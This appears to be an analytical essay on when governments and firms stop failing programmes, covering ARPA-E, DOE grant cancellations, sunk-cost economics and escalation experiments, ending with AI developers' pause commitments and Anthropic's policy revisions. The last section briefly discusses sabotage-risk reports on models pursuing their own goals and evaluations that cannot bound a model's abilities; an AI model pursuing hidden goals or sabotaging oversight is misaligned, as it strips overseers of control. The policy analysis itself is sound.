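Having a portfolio of projects probably matters as much. A director with 10 or 20 projects expects some to fail, and ending one does not mean the programme has failed. But when Gates cancelled the vehicles and Cheney cancelled the bomber, the Army and the Navy were each left without a weapon they had planned around.

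ARPA-E's directors also serve terms of about three years, so they often inherit projects that somebody else chose. If escalation of commitment were the main obstacle to stopping, we might expect more terminations after a change of director. About 70 per cent of projects changed director, but the change had no significant relationship with early termination. The test is weak because there were only 25 terminations, and it cannot show how people with permanent jobs would behave because every ARPA-E director is temporary. Still, short terms are the least well supported of the usual explanations.

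The same kind of agency can be stricter at some times than at others. According to Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2018), in *Funding Breakthrough Research*, the defence research agency DARPA relied on backing the right people in the 1960s and 1990s. Under George Heilmeier in the 1970s and Tony Tether from 2001, it emphasised go/no-go reviews instead, and under Tether a project ended if it missed a milestone. Small projects and short terms make stopping possible, but someone in charge still has to want to stop. All four authors had worked on the National Academies assessment, so the paper and the assessment are not independent accounts.

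Individual ARPA-E projects have few defenders, but the agency has many. AAU (2026), an association of research universities, promotes it by noting that it has funded more than 1,700 projects in nearly every state. President Trump's latest budget request proposed cutting the agency by almost half, Grist reports, while a review ordered by Congress recommended a significant expansion. Cohen and Noll's argument applies to the agency too. ARPA-E can drop a battery project in a quarter, but abolishing ARPA-E would require overcoming opposition in Congress.

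### When the criterion is a pretext

A government can cite poor performance to end projects it dislikes for other reasons. On 2 October 2025 the Energy Department announced that it was terminating awards worth about $7.56 billion. It said the projects did too little to meet the country's energy needs, were not economically viable and would bring taxpayers no net gain.

The department had announced a "case-by-case" review of earlier awards that May, but the review was not a precommitted gate. Recipients had not agreed to these tests when they took the money, and the announcement gave no figure that a project had to reach. The timing was also suspicious, because a day earlier Russell Vought, the White House budget director, had written that nearly $8 billion for "the Left's climate agenda" was being cancelled. He listed 16 states, all of which had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024.

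The city of Saint Paul and five organisations sued over seven grants worth $27.6 million. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) records that the department terminated 315 awards, and that one recipient was in Canada and all the others were in states that had not voted for Trump. Government lawyers conceded that a recipient's location in a "Blue State" was a primary reason for selecting its award for termination, and that comparable awards elsewhere were kept. In one methane-monitoring scheme, the department cancelled awards to recipients in California and Illinois but kept substantively identical ones in Oklahoma and Pennsylvania.

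Judge Amit Mehta ruled in January 2026 that the terminations violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. He applied the most lenient standard, which requires only that the government's distinction have a rational connection to a legitimate purpose. The department said it was matching its grants to its energy priorities, but it could not explain how considering a state's vote helped it do so.

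In June the same judge overturned the cancellation of another 11 projects worth $82.1 million (DiGangi, 2026, *Judge overturns DOE’s cancellation of $82.1M in clean energy grants*). The two rulings together cover about 1.5 per cent of the savings the department had announced.

The department made a fuller admission on 15 July 2026, in a filing in a separate case in California. Smart Cities Dive reports that the department conceded it had included grants in the October announcement "based solely on the political identity of the grant recipient's state", and not because of any cost or performance factor. Fortune (2026) points out that this contradicts repeated statements by Chris Wright, the Energy Secretary.

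According to the filing, the department first identified 624 grants for cancellation in both kinds of state, and the White House budget office then picked the ones to cancel in October. The admission therefore leaves open that some of the 624 were poor investments, but merit cannot explain why only those in one political group of states lost their money that day. Later decisions also suggest that merit does not explain the difference. According to Clean Air Task Force's *Continued uncertainty* (2026), by April 2026 the department had decided to keep or modify only 16 of the 340 awards on the announced October list (5 per cent), compared with 268 of the 308 on a second October list that the press had reported but the department had not announced (87 per cent).

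The department's acting inspector general told members of Congress that her office would examine whether the cancellations followed "established criteria", the Daily Herald reports. GAO found that the department's office for large clean energy demonstrations shrank from 285 staff to about 40 between January and June 2025 and lost everyone who did independent assessments. GAO thought the office would probably be unable to carry out in-depth reviews at its main decision points. The department therefore cited project performance a few months after losing much of its ability to measure it.

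The plaintiffs could expose the pretext because they had hundreds of awards to compare. If a government cancelled a single collider or bomber on the same vague grounds, there would be no identical project in a politically friendlier state to compare it with. The best protection then is a numerical criterion, set before the work starts and measured by someone other than the official who wants to cancel.

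Congress chose a weaker remedy. Latitude Media reports that a spending law signed in January 2026 requires the department to notify the appropriations committees before it terminates any award above $1 million. The department may still cancel the award after notifying them.

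## Why are criteria waived, and is waiving always a mistake?

Waiving a criterion is often the best choice at the time. When a government has already spent most of a budget, the finished system may be worth more than the remaining cost, even if the project should never have begun. But sponsors who foresee this can bid low and rely on getting a waiver later. Officials may also continue a project when stopping would be better. In experiments, many managers stick with a failing product even though the figures they are given favour dropping it.

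### The case for carrying on

Money already spent is gone whatever the government does next, so it should not affect the decision. Statman and Caldwell give the standard rule from finance, which is to compare a project's net present value if it continues with its net present value if it stops. Net present value means future benefits minus future costs, with later sums counting for less than immediate ones. Leaving that discount aside, a government should continue if:

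chance of success × value of success > remaining cost

Suppose a government approves a project with a budget of 100. It has spent 80 when engineers raise their estimate of the total cost to 150. Success would be worth 120, and the chance of success is 0.7.

- The remaining cost is 150 − 80 = 70.
- The expected value is 0.7 × 120 = 84.
- Continuing is therefore worth 14 more than stopping.

Over its whole life, the project costs 150 and has an expected return of 84, an expected loss of 66. Stopping now would lose 80, so the government should finish the project, although it should have refused it at the start. Even at the original price of 100, the project was worth starting only if its chance of success was above 83 per cent.

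Closing a project can also cost money, as it would have with NASA's Dawn probe, or recover some, and a real decision has to account for that. It also has to account for what else the remaining 70 could pay for. If another project would return 90 for the same money, the government should stop this one even though 84 is more than 70.

Officials can also pay for information before they commit the rest of the money. Suppose the first 20 of the remaining 70 buys a test that reveals for certain whether the project works. The government would then spend the other 50 only after a good result, and its expected gain would rise from 14 to 0.7 × (120 − 50) − 20 = 29. This is a good reason to respond to a breach with a new review gate instead of an unconditional waiver.

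The rule depends on an accurate estimate of the remaining cost. In the example, an overrun of 20 per cent on the last 70 would eliminate the gain. The project has already overrun by 50 per cent, and a similar overrun on the remaining work would raise the cost of that work to 105. Estimates usually improve as there is less left to guess, but a project whose price keeps rising can pass the test every time. If the engineers spend the 70 and then ask for another 60, continuing will again look right. The government will then have paid 210 for something worth 84 on average.

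### Why a sensible waiver can be a bad policy

A stopping criterion is time inconsistent if it is best to announce beforehand but no longer best to follow when the moment comes. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed how this problem arises in economic policy. The committee for the economics Nobel Prize (2004) counted the paper among the two joint articles for which it honoured them. The argument runs as follows:

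1. People decide what to do today partly on the basis of what they expect the government to do later.
2. Later, the government can no longer change those decisions. It chooses the best policy for the situation it now faces.
3. People can predict this, so they respond to the policy the government will eventually prefer and disregard the one it announced.
4. The result is worse than if the government had been able to bind itself, although it made the best available choice at each point.

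Kydland and Prescott give the example of a flood plain where a government would rather have no houses. People would not build there if they believed that the government would never build flood defences. But they know that it will protect the houses once they exist, so they build them, and army engineers later build dams.

The mathematics is short. Let S be social welfare, x₁ and x₂ people's decisions in two periods, and π₂ the government's policy in the second. A government that waits until the second period and then does its best will choose π₂ so that:

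(∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0

A government that could fix π₂ in advance would include another term:

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ + (∂x₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)] = 0

The extra term is the effect of the expected later policy on people's first decision. It is zero only if people ignore the later policy when making that decision, or if their response does not affect welfare. Otherwise the two governments choose differently.

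In a technology programme, the low bid corresponds to the house and the waiver to the dam. Suppose a contractor knows that the project in the example will cost 150. It gets nothing if it bids honestly, but wins the work if it bids 100 and exaggerates the chance of success. Once the government has spent 80, granting a waiver is in the government's interest.

Better officials would not solve this problem, because it arises in Kydland and Prescott's analysis even though policymakers agree on their goals, know the effects of their actions and take the whole future into account. In their flood plain example, the remedy is a law against building there. The nearest equivalent for a large programme is a strict gate before construction, like the one at which NASA stopped its GEMS telescope.

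### The soft budget constraint

The Hungarian economist János Kornai observed that state firms in socialist economies paid little attention to their losses because they knew the state would cover them. Economists call this a soft budget constraint. Most explanations were political, such as a government's wish to avoid unemployment. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, showed that it can arise even if the lender cares only about profit:

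1. A bank lends one unit of capital to a project without knowing whether the project is good or poor. A good project finishes after one period and makes a profit.
2. A poor project has nothing to show after one period and needs a second unit.
3. Suppose that the poor project, once complete, would return 1.4 to the bank. It would have cost 2, so the bank would never have chosen it knowingly. But the first unit is already spent, and a return of 1.4 on the second is worth having, so the bank pays.
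4. People with poor projects foresee this and apply for loans.

The problem occurs whenever the return from finishing is between 1 and 2. Dewatripont and Maskin regard a soft budget as normal and ask what could harden it.

Their answer is to divide the money. Suppose the first bank has only one unit, so a second bank must provide the other. A poor project's return depends on how carefully the first bank supervises it, which the second bank cannot observe. Because the first bank must share the proceeds, it has less reason to supervise well. If the expected return falls from 1.4 to 0.9 as a result, nobody will rescue the project, so people with poor projects stop applying. Borrowers believe the two banks' threat to stop because two banks are worse at rescuing projects than one.

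A government is likely to rescue a project more readily than a bank would. Dewatripont and Maskin show that a lender that maximises the welfare of everyone involved is more willing to rescue projects, because it also counts what the people running the project gain from finishing. They add that central governments have too much ready money because governments can print it.

Hard budgets can also discourage worthwhile slow projects. In a fuller version of the model, capable people can choose between a quick project with a modest profit and a slow one with a large profit. If they expect lenders to cut off slow projects, they choose the quick one. The economy can settle into small lenders and short projects even though everyone would be at least as well off with large lenders and long projects. A strict funder might likewise have discouraged the National Ignition Facility, which reached its goal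 ten years late.

### When is a threat to stop believable?

In the model, sponsors believe the threat to cancel when the remaining cost exceeds what finishing is worth to the person deciding. This condition is easiest to meet early, while the remaining cost is still high. If a project can breach its cost cap only when it is nearly complete, as the James Webb Space Telescope did, sponsors will rarely believe the threat.

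Criteria are also harder to waive when a rescue requires someone else's money or consent. Dewatripont and Maskin note that renegotiation becomes harder as more parties have to agree. This helped the government under the A-12 bomber's fixed-price contract, because the companies could get new terms only if the Defense Secretary approved extraordinary relief. For the A400M, the need for consent made cancellation harder instead, because all seven governments had to agree to cancel the whole contract.

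Finally, the sponsor has to lose something if the project stops. If the government pays a contractor's costs until the day of cancellation, a low bid may be profitable even when the contractor expects no waiver. NASA avoided this in its cargo programme by paying companies only for completed milestones. Dewatripont and Maskin doubt that threats to punish the sponsor instead are credible if the same people are needed to finish the work.

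### Do managers persist when the figures are against them?

Psychologists have studied escalation of commitment since the 1970s, mostly by giving people a failing investment and asking what they would do next. The most relevant experiment is by Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, who asked senior executives whether to drop a failing new product. They tested five ways of making it easier to stop:

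| Decision aid | Result |
|---|---|
| Emphasise uncertainty and possible bad outcomes | Little effect |
| Emphasise what else the money could do | Little effect |
| Managers set their own stopping rule at launch | Little effect |
| Managers commit at launch to a rule set for them | Among the two most effective |
| A new person makes the later decision | Slightly better still |

None of the five removed the bias completely. *Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006) reports that 45 to 100 per cent of the managers continued with the product, depending on the condition, while 27 of 41 in a control group dropped it. All 20 academic experts who saw the financial information chose to stop.

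The failure of the self-set rules is bad news for precommitment, because organisations often write their own stopping criteria. But an earlier experiment points the other way. Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared six techniques for reducing commitment to a losing course. According to Pala, Vriens and Vennix, in *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*, three of them worked:

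- asking people to set minimum targets in advance, with a change of policy if they missed them;
- making a bad result less threatening to the decision maker; and
- telling people that others would judge how they reached the decision.

Asking for a detailed list of pros and cons did not help, and judging people by their results increased their commitment. Participants in this experiment set their own targets, as did the executives in the condition that had little effect. The results may differ because Simonson and Staw measured how much money people put in after bad news, whereas the executives had to choose between continuing and stopping. A target might lead people to spend less but not to quit. The finding about judging people by their decision process is also in doubt, since two later experiments, the second with a stronger version of the same treatment, found no effect.

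#### Is responsibility the cause?

The usual explanation for escalation is that people want to justify their earlier choice. Biyalogorsky and colleagues tested this with 142 business students and midlevel managers. Participants read about a company that could invest $2.5 million in machinery to make an improved truck valve. Some made the launch decision themselves and heard that success would help their careers. Others only gave their opinions anonymously, and then heard that they had spent the next two years on a different project.

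Everyone then learned that the valve had sold badly because of a production fault that could not be corrected, and that selling the equipment would bring in more than continuing. The researchers excluded 12 people who had rejected the launch or whose forecasts implied they would have. Of the remaining 130, 68 (52 per cent) continued anyway.

People who had made the launch decision were more likely to continue, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for how each person rated the product's prospects. Participants who began with a favourable view gave too little weight to the bad news, whether or not they had made the launch decision. A new official who has spent years hearing how promising the programme is may therefore be little help.

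This may explain why changing the decision maker has mixed results outside the laboratory. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989) tested the idea in a working organisation and found only conditional support. At ARPA-E, projects that changed director were no more likely to end early. *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?* (Boulding, Guha and Staelin, 2017) also questions whether a change is always necessary when a first investment mainly buys the option to continue later.

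#### A limit can become a target

A stopping rule can even encourage people to continue. Liang (2021), in *The goal is attainable*, gave a similar valve case to 128 business students and told some of them that the product must have at least 25 per cent of the market. After two years it had 23.75 per cent. Of the students with the rule, 72.6 per cent continued, against 50.8 per cent of those without it. In a second experiment with 129 students, the minimum was 10 per cent and the product reached 9.5 per cent. This time 60 per cent of those with the rule continued, against 42.9 per cent of those without it, but the difference was only marginally significant.

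In both cases the product had breached the limit, so the students with the rule should have stopped. Liang argues that they compared the result with the limit instead of the company's original goal, and a narrow miss looked easy to fix. The effect was strongest among students who had no responsibility for the launch. In the first experiment, 68.8 per cent of them continued when they had the rule, compared with 35.5 per cent when they did not. A programme that is 26 per cent over budget when its limit is 25 per cent may seem to need only a small correction, although it has missed its budget by a wide margin.

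#### How solid is the evidence?

The founding experiment on escalation of commitment has not replicated well. In 1976 Barry Staw reported that people put more money into a failing choice if they had made that choice themselves. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one mixed and one failed replication. The failed one is *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek and colleagues, 2021), in which 365 participants showed no escalation and invested more in the more promising projects. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw's result.

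The wider literature is more favourable. According to Liang, a 2012 meta-analysis by Sleesman and colleagues concluded that people's wish to justify themselves was a powerful cause of escalation. It also found no difference between undergraduates, graduate students and working professionals. But a meta-analysis can inherit the faults of the studies it pools, so the failed replication still matters. It seems safer to conclude that many people persist too long in some settings than to rely on any one explanation.

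In 2000, Mark Keil, Joan Mann and Arun Rai estimated from a survey of information systems auditors that 30 to 40 per cent of software projects showed some escalation. The theory that best separated those projects from the rest included a "completion effect", in which people become keener to continue as the end approaches. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Cutting Your Losses* describes a child support system that Lockheed Martin agreed to build for California in three years for $75.5 million. By 1995 the system was still unfinished and the estimate had reached $260 million. The state cancelled it in 1997.

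The completion effect is not necessarily a mistake. As a project nears its end, the remaining cost falls, so the forward-looking rule also favours continuing. It is hard to tell from a survey of auditors which managers misjudged their projects and which applied this rule correctly.

### Do these results apply to governments?

The results of the valve experiments probably apply to individual officials, but they explain less about what governments do. In the experiments, one person decides and the figures show that stopping is better. In a large state programme, many people share the decision, and they disagree about what a missile or a telescope is worth. A minister might also have a reason to continue, such as jobs or an alliance, even if critics think it a poor one.

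Governments may be more prone to escalation than companies, because a company that keeps funding failures can go bankrupt and a government department usually cannot. *Do Real Options Lead to Escalation of Commitment?* (2004) argues that escalation is likely mainly outside unregulated businesses run for profit. This argument is theoretical, however, and few studies have directly compared governments with companies.

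Government cases seldom show whether officials continued a programme because of bias or sensible calculation, since both lead to the same decision. The best evidence is what officials knew and wrote at the time. The US Air Force's logistics system is one of the clearer examples of bias, because its managers kept promoting the benefits of the whole system after the Pentagon had told them to work on only one part. But officials did not need to be biased to continue the Webb telescope, because most of the money had been spent and the remaining work was fairly well understood.

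### Are the first estimates honest?

The case for strict limits depends partly on why projects overrun. *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (Flyvbjerg, 2014) reports that nine out of ten megaprojects, which typically cost $1 billion or more, go over budget. On average, rail projects cost 44.7 per cent more than forecast and attract 51.4 per cent less traffic, while road projects cost 20.4 per cent more. About one in six large computing projects overruns much further, by 200 per cent on average.

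Flyvbjerg concludes that misleading information about costs and benefits is normal. Sponsors compete for approval, so the projects that look best on paper are often those with the most flattering forecasts, a pattern he calls "survival of the unfittest". Organisations also commit to one design too early and stop seriously considering alternatives. He finds that forecasts have not improved over the 70 years for which comparable data exist, which is hard to explain if forecasters make honest mistakes and learn from them.

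However, honest forecasts can produce a similar pattern. Rasmusen (1992) points out that if estimates contain random errors, a project that looks unusually profitable is probably less profitable than it appears. Governments reject projects whose estimates are too pessimistic, so those errors go unnoticed. Suppose that similar projects cost 150 on average, and an honest engineer estimates a new one at 100. If the estimate and the past record deserve equal weight, the best guess is 125, and a government that budgets 100 should expect an overrun of 25 per cent. Such overruns would recur decade after decade unless the people approving projects corrected for them, so the lack of improvement does not prove that sponsors are dishonest.

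Other critics, including Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, object to measuring overruns from an early estimate, because a project's scope often changes before construction. Adding stations to a railway, for example, raises its cost. But governments use early estimates to decide whether to build, so Flyvbjerg's starting point is reasonable for judging approvals.

An older defence of low estimates comes from the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued in 1967 that people underestimate both the difficulty of a project and their own ability to overcome it, so an optimistic forecast can lead them into something worthwhile. He called this the Hiding Hand. Flyvbjerg rejects the idea as unfounded and thinks it has corrupted planning. His figures for rail support him, since costs rose and benefits fell short.

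A credible threat to stop a programme can deter sponsors from bidding low on purpose. But if sponsors are honest but optimistic, their programmes will be stopped only after the money has been spent, so it is better to raise their estimates before approval. David Packard's 1969 reforms may have worked partly by making the Pentagon's weapons programmes start from more realistic baselines.

### Two ways to be wrong

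A government facing a breach can stop a project that would have succeeded or continue one that will fail. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester call these omission and commission errors. In the example, with 70 left to spend and a possible value of 120, the stakes are:

| | Would succeed | Would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Gain 50 | Lose 70 |
| Stop | Miss a gain of 50 | Avoid a loss of 70 |

If a programme has 70 left to spend and success would be worth 120, continuing is the better choice when the chance of success is above 70 ÷ 120, or 58 per cent. If only 10 were left to spend, a chance above 8 per cent would be enough. Wrongly continuing is therefore the more expensive mistake early on, but wrongly stopping becomes more expensive near the end. This favours stricter gates before construction than after it.

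People find it hard to learn from these errors because they can see when a continued project fails but rarely find out whether a stopped one would have worked. NASA's Dawn probe is an exception, because the agency reversed the cancellation and the mission succeeded. In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel and colleagues found that the two errors have different effects on how far a manager persists with the next project, so an official's judgement may depend on which mistake he or she made last.

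#### Why later success proves little

A waiver can be a bad bet and still pay off. Suppose a government spends 70 for a one-in-five chance of getting 120, which has an expected value of 24. If ten governments make the same choice, they will spend 700 in total, and on average two of their projects will succeed and return 240 between them. Each success will look like proof that critics of the waiver were wrong.

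The later success of Webb and the National Ignition Facility is not enough to conclude that the extra money was well spent. We would also need to consider what the same money could have achieved elsewhere, and whether spending it encouraged the next sponsor to bid low. A waiver can also be reasonable even if the project later fails. In the original example, continuing is the right choice even though it fails three times in ten.

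A fairer test would compare the results of every waiver of a given type, including those for forgotten projects, with the chances of success that officials wrote down when they decided. If projects that officials gave a 70 per cent chance succeeded about 70 per cent of the time, the officials' judgement would deserve some trust.

### When is a rigid rule better than judgement?

A strict rule is better than allowing waivers when deterring bad projects saves more than stopping unfinished ones wastes. In the example, a project loses 66 over its life if it gets a waiver and 80 if a strict rule stops it. A project that sponsors never propose loses nothing, so the strict rule does better if it deters more than 17.5 per cent of bad projects.

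That threshold is the gain from finishing divided by the money already spent, here 14 ÷ 80. If finishing would gain 50 instead, the rule would have to deter 62.5 per cent. If the gain were greater than 80, the project would have been worth starting even at its true cost, and deterring it would do harm. A rigid rule is therefore most useful against projects that were clearly bad investments from the start.

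The calculation leaves out sound projects that sponsors never propose because they fear bad luck will cause a breach. It also assumes that a breach means the project is bad, which is often untrue when the limit is on unit cost. The Small Diameter Bomb, for example, breached such a limit while the price of each bomb was falling. Judgement is better than a fixed criterion when sound projects often breach the limit, or when the value of success can change a lot during the work.

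The case for rules is stronger when officials depend on the sponsor for their information. To judge each case on its merits, an official needs good estimates of the remaining cost and the chance of success, and the sponsor has a strong incentive to make both look favourable. A limit that an outsider can check from a date or a bank statement is harder to dispute, though it measures less of what matters to the decision.

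A government can also keep the power to waive criteria but make it difficult to use. It could require a new estimate from outside the programme, a decision by someone who has not spent years promoting the programme, and another body's approval for new money. NASA's 30 per cent rule would come fairly close to this if Congress had to vote on each project separately, because legislators would have to look at the overrun before funding it.

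## What have AI developers promised to stop for, and what happened?

No AI developer has announced abandoning a model because it met a written pause condition. OpenAI came closest in August 2026, when it paused some work on a model called Astra because it could not rule out that Astra had crossed the company's highest threshold for hacking ability. It released Astra 27 days later with stronger safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic, which had published the first policy of this kind in 2023, removed its general promise to pause. At that point it had not declared that any of its models met the condition. Developers have also held back models and halted training when no written rule required it.

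### How a conditional pause works

A conditional pause commitment has four parts:

1. A capability threshold describes an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as helping amateurs to make a biological weapon.
2. A test measures whether the model has that ability.
3. A required safeguard reduces the danger. It might be a filter that blocks harmful answers, or security that keeps thieves from copying the model.
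4. If the safeguard is missing, the developer halts deployment or further development until it is ready.

Suppose a developer finds that volunteers with a basic science degree plan a dangerous experiment much better with its model than without it. The developer must then install a filter before release, even if building the filter delays the release by three months.

A weapons programme can rarely reverse a cost overrun, but an AI developer can meet its condition for continuing by building the required safeguard, so it can keep its promise without stopping for long. On the outcome scale, a project that continues under stronger safeguards after its model crosses a threshold counts as "reached and restructured". A project counts as "reached and stopped" only if all of it halts because the safeguard is missing.

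The test is the weakest part. A poor score is good evidence that a model is not dangerous, but a high score may only mean that the test was too easy. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its models pass most of the quick tests. The company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests are not enough to show that it is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models exist by the time such studies finish.

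Tests of research ability have the same problem. In June 2026 the independent evaluation group METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR judged from other evidence that Mythos 5 probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks.

The default after an inconclusive result therefore depends on what has to be proved. A developer is more likely to continue if a halt requires proof that the model has crossed the threshold than if the developer must show that it has not. Anthropic chose the second, more cautious rule in October 2024, when it began to require a positive case that each model was far enough from the thresholds.

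### What the companies promised

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, committed in 2023 to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build them faster than it could meet their safety requirements. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, quoted this sentence in reply to a critic who doubted that the policy was clear about when the company would pause, as the blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

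Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, jointly promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 that each would set its own thresholds for intolerable risk. In the extreme case, they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A model at the "High" threshold needs safeguards before release. At the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Taken literally, the halt could end once OpenAI had specified these measures, but a separate clause requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development.

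Google DeepMind made a weaker promise. In the February 2025 version of its framework, the response to a model that existing safeguards could not make safe "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold".

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. It gave a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years as a typical trigger, and left the details to case-by-case agreements. OpenAI has not publicly invoked the promise. Nobody outside the company has a say in whether a rival qualifies, and a company has little reason to decide that a competitor is both ahead and trustworthy.

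| Promise | Who decides | Default | If rivals go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI charter, 2018 | Not stated | Keep competing | Stop and help, if the rival is careful enough |
| Anthropic, 2023 | The company | Pause until safeguards are ready | May loosen limits in an "extreme emergency" |
| Seoul, 2024 | Each company | No development or deployment | No exception |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Internal councils | None fixed, a hold is one option | Adoption may depend on other developers |
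| OpenAI, April 2025 | Senior leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Halt at Critical | May lower safeguards on three conditions |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chief executive and a safety officer | Continue, except in two situations | Usually no duty to delay |

OpenAI may lower its safeguards only if it has rigorously confirmed that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

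In every case, the company that wants to continue also decides whether it has to stop. The Nunn-McCurdy Act has a similar weakness, but it requires the Secretary of Defense to answer to Congress by a legal deadline.

### How Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic calls its policy the Responsible Scaling Policy. The original version sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with stricter safeguards than the last. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a log of the changes since then:

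| Date | Version | Main change to the stopping rules |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1.0 | Pause if the safeguards for a model's level are not ready |
| October 2024 | 2.0 | One threshold becomes a "checkpoint", and tests may be six months apart instead of three |
| March 2025 | 2.1 | No more duty to define the next level's tests in advance |
| May 2025 | 2.2 | Level 3 security no longer has to stop certain insiders |
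| February 2026 | 3.0 | General pause removed, narrower duty to delay added |
| April 2026 | 3.1 | Threshold for automated research clarified |
| April 2026 | 3.2 | A company trust gains the power to request outside reviews |
| May 2026 | 3.3 | Threshold for new biological and chemical weapons revised |
| July 2026 | 3.4 | Threshold for automated research revised again |

Some of the early changes look like rebaselining. Anthropic's 2023 policy required stronger safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive without human help. In 2024 the company decided that this ability, at the level first specified, did not justify those safeguards, so reaching it would only prompt more tests. This case falls under "limit moved before it was reached".

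Anthropic also admitted in 2024 that it had broken some of its own testing rules. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and one set of tests was not designed to provide the safety margin the policy required (Anthropic, 2026). The new version of the policy doubled the time allowed between tests and replaced the fixed margin with a more general requirement. Unlike a Pentagon manager hiding an overrun, the company disclosed the lapses, which it judged had posed minimal risk.

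The March 2025 change may have mattered more. Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below, because dangerous abilities did not appear in neat groups. Two months later, it put level 3 safeguards into use. It never fully defined the levels above, so it had no clear condition for its next pause.

#### What version 3.0 removed and what it kept

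Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 24 February 2026, removed the general promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic turned some of its former commitments into recommendations for the whole industry, including security strong enough to stop a government from stealing a model. It kept its level 3 protections and added regular Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals that it does not treat as hard commitments.

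It also introduced a duty to delay development and deployment in either of two situations:

- Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and hold back its work for as long as that takes. The duty lapses if Anthropic stops believing that it is well ahead.
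- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that kind of argument. Anthropic must then match or exceed their overall level of protection before it goes on.

These situations leave out what may be the most likely case, in which three developers are a few months apart and one of them is careless. Anthropic would then have no duty to delay, because it would have no clear lead and not all of its competitors would be careful. Even when it does have a lead, the duty ends once the lead is no longer significant. A company six months ahead would have to delay for less than six months if its rivals kept making progress.

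The threshold is also high. A model is "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has probably doubled the pace of AI progress. If AI normally improves ninefold in a year, because computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple, then doubling the pace would fit two years of progress into one, an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

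Since a change in July 2026, a model does not cross Anthropic's threshold if AI tools greatly speed up research but other obstacles keep the overall pace steady. Anthropic argues that the trend would then probably continue without accelerating, and that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. However, the change means a company could come to depend heavily on AI researchers without triggering the threshold.

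Since April Anthropic has stated explicitly that it may also pause in other circumstances, but this gives it permission and imposes no duty.

#### Why the company changed it

Anthropic gave three main reasons for the rewrite. Its tests could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act. Governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness than safety. The strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve, and it cited a RAND study that found security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

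These reasons rest on the argument that if one careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had "not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for. It therefore changed the rule based on a forecast, which outsiders will find hard to check.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, report another justification. The old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so could lead to very costly safeguards or even a pause. Any rule has this weakness if those bound by it decide whether it has been triggered, and Pentagon managers had a similar incentive to keep their programmes just short of a breach. Removing the consequence makes an honest warning more likely but also less useful, because nobody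 has to act on it.

### Had a model met the old condition?

Anthropic's old policy probably did not require it to pause. The policy required a pause only if a model had crossed a threshold and Anthropic lacked the safeguards for that threshold. Anthropic had level 3 safeguards in place and had not declared that any model had crossed a higher threshold.

The threshold that came closest to being crossed was AI R&D-4, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. The company acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like.

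Crossing that threshold would probably have led to more paperwork rather than a pause. The main extra requirement was a detailed case explaining how Anthropic had reduced the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. The company had practised writing one in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which described the risk as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published a similar report on Opus 4.6 the day it announced that the model was below the threshold.

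Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February 2026, argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. This criticism of the argument does not mean that the risk was high.

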